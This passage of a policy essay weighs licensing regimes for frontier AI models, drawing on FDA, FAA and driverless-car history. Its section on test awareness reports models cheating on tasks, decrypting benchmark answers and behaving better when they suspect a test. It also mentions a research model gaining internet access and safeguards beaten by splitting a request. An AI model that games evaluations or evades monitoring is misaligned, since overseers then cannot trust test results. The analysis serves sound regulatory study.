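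It also required the Under Secretary to revoke a verification organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This should discourage careless approvals, but it also gives evaluators a reason to list every weakness they can think of, because a reported weakness can later serve as a defence. A long list of minor weaknesses can make a serious one easy to miss.

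Payment is harder to get right. The July bill let a developer pay its compliance auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. Verification organisations would have had to disclose their funding sources. Anthropic's draft also lets developers pay, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That rule prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, and evaluators would know this.

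The risk is greater in Anthropic's draft because evaluators certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators, but according to Hashim, the draft never lets Commerce set them.

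The FDA's outside reviewers have the same conflict of interest, but the agency catches some of their mistakes by making the final decision itself. An AI regulator would need enough expertise to do the same. The SAFE AI Act avoids the payment problem by using government evaluators, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire from a small group of people.

### What CAISI could realistically check

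A requirement for approval stops a dangerous model only if the agency can recognise one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a related criticism of the blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. It said the plan depended on things "that do not yet exist", among them evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expected these to take years to build. It worried most that Congress could override state laws immediately, then wait years for the federal tests meant to replace them. The three main bills avoid that gap by leaving stronger state laws in place, but Anthropic's draft doesn't.

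Money is probably the easier part. The June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). At the FDA device centre's 2025 ratio of staff to review costs, that would pay for about 260 people, or fewer if CAISI had to match AI companies' salaries and buy computing power for its tests.

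But the FDA handles thousands of submissions a year. If CAISI had to review 50 models, it could spend $2 million on each. That might well be enough for a serious evaluation if evaluators knew what to look for.

The number of reviews depends heavily on what counts as a new model. The July FRONTIER text called for a new review after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that made another assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the criteria. California and the FDA have both struggled with the same question. Under a loose rule, a developer can turn an approved model into a much more capable one through a series of updates, but a strict rule could leave CAISI with hundreds of reviews a year, most of them for harmless changes.

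### Safety cases that developers already write

Some developers have started writing safety cases for their own use. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now does so, and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

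That incident happened before any release, so a law that applies only at release would not have covered it. This is a good reason to prefer the SAFE AI Act's approach, which has evaluators test a model before the company deploys it internally. The July FRONTIER text took a middle position. It defined "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, but it also required a developer's framework to explain how the company decided whether to use a model itself.

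A regulator could ask for these safety cases instead of inventing its own form. Suppose a company argues that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon, because it refuses dangerous requests and a separate program watches for any that get through. As evidence, it reports that testers tried 10,000 times to get round the safeguards and failed every time. By the rule of three, that would put the safeguards' failure rate below about one in 3,300. But real attackers search for an attempt that works rather than picking attempts at random, and the first person to find one can post it online for everyone else.

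A good reviewer would therefore care less about the number of attempts than about who made them, how long they had and what they knew about the safeguards. The reviewer would also want to see the attempts that nearly worked. OpenAI's staff can already ask for all of this, but they work for the company that wants to release the model, much as the Nimrod's manufacturers wrote its safety case.

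## What does the record predict for licensing frontier AI models?

Suppose Congress barred developers from releasing a frontier model until an agency was satisfied that it was safe, but didn't define "safe". The history of driverless cars, medical software and aircraft supports seven predictions about the first three years of such a law. The percentages below are judgements, not calculations, and may be too confident, because regulators' best-documented decisions on these products are mostly the ones that went wrong. The second percentage accounts for how AI models differ from the earlier products.

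| Prediction | From the record | For AI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency will judge models by proxies | 95% | 95% | Most decisions rest on estimates of the harm itself, and the agency can show that such estimates have been accurate |
| Most of the test evidence will come from developers | 90% | 80% | Government or independent testers produce most of the results that the agency cites |
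| The agency will formally refuse few models, and rely on conditions and delay | 85% | 85% | It refuses more than one in ten of the applications it decides |
| The first suspension or revocation will follow an incident or a false statement | 80% | 65% | It follows a routine test of a model that had caused no known trouble |
| Early approvals will become the benchmark for later ones | 70% | 60% | The agency refuses a model that did as well as an approved one on the same tests |
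| Updates will take up most of the reviewers' time | 60% | 75% | Reviewers spend most of their hours on entirely new models |
| Developers will find lawful routes around full review | 75% | 85% | Nearly all of the most capable models, including those that only company staff use, go through it |

### What the agency would rely on

The best-supported prediction is that an AI agency would rely on proxies, since all three agencies did. It would probably use training compute, scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the hours testers spent attacking a model's safeguards.

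Even drug regulation, the usual example of a strict regime, relies on proxies. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth, because these are available sooner than data on deaths. But researchers can check later whether the patients whose tumours shrank also lived longer. They can't do the same for a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a bioweapon, because there is no history of AI-assisted epidemics to compare the results with. A bad proxy could therefore stay in use much longer in AI regulation.

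Applicants supplied most of the evidence in all three fields, including Cruise's summary of its test drives and the nail test on the 787's battery. An AI agency would have one big advantage because software is easy to copy. The FAA can't burn the batteries of a hundred airliners to test them, but a government tester with access to a model could run thousands of copies overnight. The most realistic tests still depend on data that only the developer has. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that replays real conversations, with the users' identities removed, to see how a new model would behave, and an agency has no such conversations of its own.

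The evidence on precedent is more mixed. Congress built precedent into the FDA's 510(k) route, and the FAA reused parts of its Airbus A380 battery conditions when it wrote the conditions for the Boeing 787. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles doesn't seem to have compared Cruise with Waymo or any other company.

AI developers already argue by comparison. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, was low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. An agency might well accept that argument, but it shouldn't do so automatically, because if a new model misbehaves as often as the old one but can do much more, each lapse may cause more harm.

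A reviewer who compared each model only with the last could also accept several increases in assessed risk, one after another. In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### What the agency would do

Refusals like Oklo's were rare, and Cruise halved its fleet without being ordered to. AI developers would have little patience with a long review, so the agency should usually be able to win a concession by threatening a few months' delay. But a law with a firm deadline would stop the agency from leaving a weak application undecided, so it might refuse some applications that developers would otherwise have withdrawn. These two effects on the number of refusals roughly cancel out.

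In these cases, regulators imposed severe sanctions only after something had gone wrong. California suspended Cruise after a crash and a misleading briefing, and the FAA grounded the 787 after two battery failures and the 737 MAX after two crashes. An AI agency could act earlier, because anyone can keep testing a released model and publish a way around its safeguards the day they find it. The government's halt to Fable 5, as Mowshowitz describes it, is another reason not to be too sure that an agency would wait for an incident.

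Software updates gave the FDA so much trouble that it ran the Pre-Cert pilot and then got a new law on planned changes. An AI agency could instead follow California and exempt routine updates. That would refute the prediction about workload but leave the risk from updates unexamined.

Companies also tend to choose the easiest lawful route, as Uber did when it moved its test cars to Arizona and Oklo did when it turned to the Department of Energy. An AI developer could train a model with slightly less computing power than the law's threshold, or keep its best model for its own staff.

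### How a frontier model differs from a car or a battery

An aircraft certificate covers one design, but it isn't obvious what an AI licence would cover. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products with the same underlying model. Customers can also retrain a model slightly, or connect it to software that lets it do more. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these variations make evidence hard to combine. Patients who take a drug all take the same molecule, but an accident with one version of a model may be weak evidence about another. The agency is therefore more likely to spend its time arguing over updates. Precedent is also less useful, because a reviewer may not be able to tell whether two models are similar enough to compare.

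Developers use their models before they release them. OpenAI's account of its work on long-running models describes how the company paused internal use of a new model after incidents, then built tests from the failures it had seen. The company learned important facts about the model by using it. This strengthens the predictions that developers will supply most of the evidence and that some of the most capable models will escape review. Carpenter and Ezell write that a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

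AI models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and by November 11 outsiders were testing Fable 5.2, two versions later. New versions therefore came at most 78 days apart on average, so a 90-day review of each would have taken longer than the average gap between them. The 787 took far longer to certify, but Boeing expected to sell it for decades. Quick replacement strengthens the prediction about updates. It also gives regulators more power to block a model through delay, since holding one for six months could amount to refusing it.

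The most worrying difference is that a model might cause harm too large to learn from. Other regulators learned largely from disasters. *Certified Safe* recounts how a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, after a company laboratory had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The following year, Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe. Carpenter and Ezell warn that society may be unable to make that kind of correction if the worst AI risks materialise. They also describe the common error of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests of banks and lenders did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

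If a wrong approval would be a million times as bad as a wrong refusal, an agency that wants to minimise expected losses should refuse any model with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe. No test can show that the risk is that low, so the agency would have to refuse every model or rely on proxies for safety. Political pressure makes proxies much more likely. But officials who took the danger seriously might suspend a model before any accident, which is another reason for the lower figure for that prediction.

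### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike an aircraft battery, a frontier model can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their scores were equivalent to picking out the test 76% to 89% of the time when given one transcript of each kind, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

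Models don't always mention that they have recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reviewer who searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognized a test would miss most cases.

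Recognising a test can inflate a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. For safety tests, the main concern is whether a model behaves better when it identifies a situation as a test, and the 2026 evidence on this is mixed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports an experiment on a single task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

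*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found a similar but weaker pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models differed in the same direction. But this is a correlation, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one task, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

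In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misunderstood what the testers want.

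Developers' own reports don't resolve this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic judged awareness of a test to have shaped something the model did in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

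A regulator therefore can't correct test results by a standard amount. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of how far tests could understate a risk. A model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

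*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. A licensing agency with a deadline couldn't decline. The paper also describes a possible remedy, in which researchers altered the internal activity of a specially trained model so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An agency would need access to the model's internals to do this, and the developer's records to replay real conversations. Test awareness therefore makes the agency more dependent on developers. It also makes a late sanction more likely, because some faults will appear only after release.

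### The argument over licences

The case for licences has two main versions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, argues for regulation because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, more information for regulators and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option for enforcement. Some of its 24 authors were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The spread of models is the best argument for acting before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft. The paper acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model isn't precise enough for a regulation.

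*Certified Safe* proposes a procedure in which a developer would need permission before training a large model, and would have to submit a timeline and estimates of how the model's abilities would grow. It argues that this would be manageable because few companies can afford such models. That is true only if updates and modified versions don't need their own reviews. It also cites the safety of US airlines, which had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024, when the paper was written. But that record followed decades of crashes and corrections, and an AI agency would begin without that experience.

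Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the method fits frontier AI. They think the greatest obstacles are enforcing rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Nobody has yet imagined some of the dangers of AI, unlike most of the dangers that drug reviewers look for. The United States employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, but there is little oversight of AI, and many developers are reluctant to share information about their models.

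Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing. Congress started regulating drugs in 1906 with inspections and the removal of products already on sale, and added review before sale only in the 1930s. Reporting rules for AI could similarly produce the measurements that a later licensing law would need. Supporters of licensing can reply that there may not be decades to wait, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe risks may call for strict rules sooner. Their objection is strongest against an open-ended mandate, since an agency can refuse a model that fails a well-defined test for one danger without having to imagine every other danger.

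AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product reaches the market and much less afterwards, though it takes no position on a new agency. The California cases fit this poorly, because the motor vehicle department accomplished more by suspending Cruise than by reviewing its application. The reason may be that a company can switch off a fleet of cars overnight but can't easily retrieve a drug from patients' homes. Similarly, a developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own servers but can't easily recall one that anyone can download.

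The institute also doubts that reviewers could list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might do, and thinks FDA methods suit particular applications better. It says one of the FDA's main achievements was making companies produce knowledge about their own drugs. An AI agency could demand much of the same kind of knowledge about models without having a veto. The institute warns that fees can make an agency beholden to the companies that pay them.

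Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, argues against licensing AI at all. Existing agencies already understand fields such as cars and medicine, it argues, while a single AI regulator would need expertise in every industry. It also argues that large companies would help shape the regulator's rules and use them against smaller rivals. Because developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, a formal audit could be obsolete before it was finished.

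A follow-up, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, that models might have to be "proven safe" like a drug. It emphasises the harm caused by delay. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The follow-up cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year.

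The point about updates is a good one, and the FDA's experience supports it. The point about expertise is strong against a regulator of all AI, but much weaker against an agency that looks only at weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The propranolol comparison exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Patients who couldn't get the drug went without it, while a customer waiting 90 days for a new model can keep using the old one and loses only the improvement between versions for that time. That could still be serious if, for instance, the new model could find security holes before criminals did.

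AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* raises a different objection, that because developers can't stop their models from making things up, a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". The worry has some merit, as the two permits California gave Cruise showed, although the argument taken literally would also rule out certifying aircraft, because engines sometimes fail.

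The law may limit all of these plans. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed with Lawfare why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting compulsory, which suggests that Congress would have to act. The follow-up to Thierer and Chilson's essay argues that requiring approval for a speech-generating tool would likely violate the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues more narrowly that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues complain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal.

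### One application, reviewed twice

Every number in this example is an assumption. A developer applies to release Model B, an AI agent that can work for hours without supervision. The developer's previous model, Model A, already has a licence. The agency has 90 days and eight reviewers, who are handling three applications at once. If each reviewer has 30 productive hours a week, Model B gets about 1,000 hours of review, somewhat more than the FDA spends on an average new type of device.

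In its 400-page application, the developer reports that Model B took no forbidden action, such as switching off its own monitoring, in 1,000 long test tasks. The developer's staff spent 500 hours trying to get the model's help with a biological weapon and failed. The model seemed to suspect it was being tested in 40% of the tasks.

Under a bare "satisfy us" rule, the reviewers spend two weeks checking that the application is complete. By day 40 they have sent 30 questions. The developer answers 26 and says that answering the other four would reveal trade secrets. One reviewer worries about the 40% figure, but the law sets no limit on it, and Model A's was 35%.

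By day 75 the reviewers agree that there is about a 2% chance that Model B is unsafe. One reviewer thinks a wrong approval would be 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which justifies approval if the chance is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and votes yes. Another thinks it would be 200 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%, and votes no. Both have read the law correctly. The head of the agency knows that the tests found no problems, that a similar model already has a licence and that the developer is threatening to sue. On day 90 the agency approves Model B and asks for quarterly reports.

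Now suppose the same eight people have fixed thresholds to work with, access to the model, money for outside experts and penalties short of a ban. Before anyone applied, the agency had published a limit of one forbidden action per 1,000 tasks, and a developer must show with 95% confidence that its model meets it. The limit applies separately to short tasks (under an hour) and long ones. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks of each kind without a forbidden action, so the reviewers can see on day 3 that 1,000 aren't enough.

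The agency then tests the model itself. It takes 3,000 short and 3,000 long tasks from records of Model A's work for many customers, with the names removed, and has copies of Model B do them all in a week. A separate program flags suspicious behaviour for the staff to read. They find no forbidden actions in the short tasks and 12 in the long ones, a rate of 0.4%, which is four times the limit. At that rate, the developer would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing none in its own 1,000 tasks. Perhaps the developer's tasks were easier or the model recognised them as tests, but the agency can act without knowing which.

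Meanwhile, three biologists attack the safeguards. After 140 hours they get useful weapons advice by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. The developer fixes the fault in ten days, and a second team then tries for 200 hours without success. Their failure doesn't rule out an attack that takes 2,000 hours, and a determined group might well spend that long. So the agency allows only laboratories it has verified to use the model for advanced biology.

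On day 85 the regulator licenses Model B for short tasks but not long ones. It also caps use at 10,000 tasks a day, because a model that just met the limit could take ten forbidden actions a day at that volume, and 1,000 a day at a million tasks. The cap doubles every two weeks if the developer's reports show the model staying within the limit, and drops if they don't. A late or false report brings a fine or a suspension. The cap would take seven doublings, or 14 weeks, to pass a million tasks a day, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

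The developer submits an update, Model B.1, on day 80, before it has a decision on the original. Under the bare rule, the reviewers would have to choose between reading another 400 pages and approving the update without reading them. With access and thresholds, they can run 6,000 tasks the developer has never seen in about a week. If B.1 fails, customers can keep using Model B.
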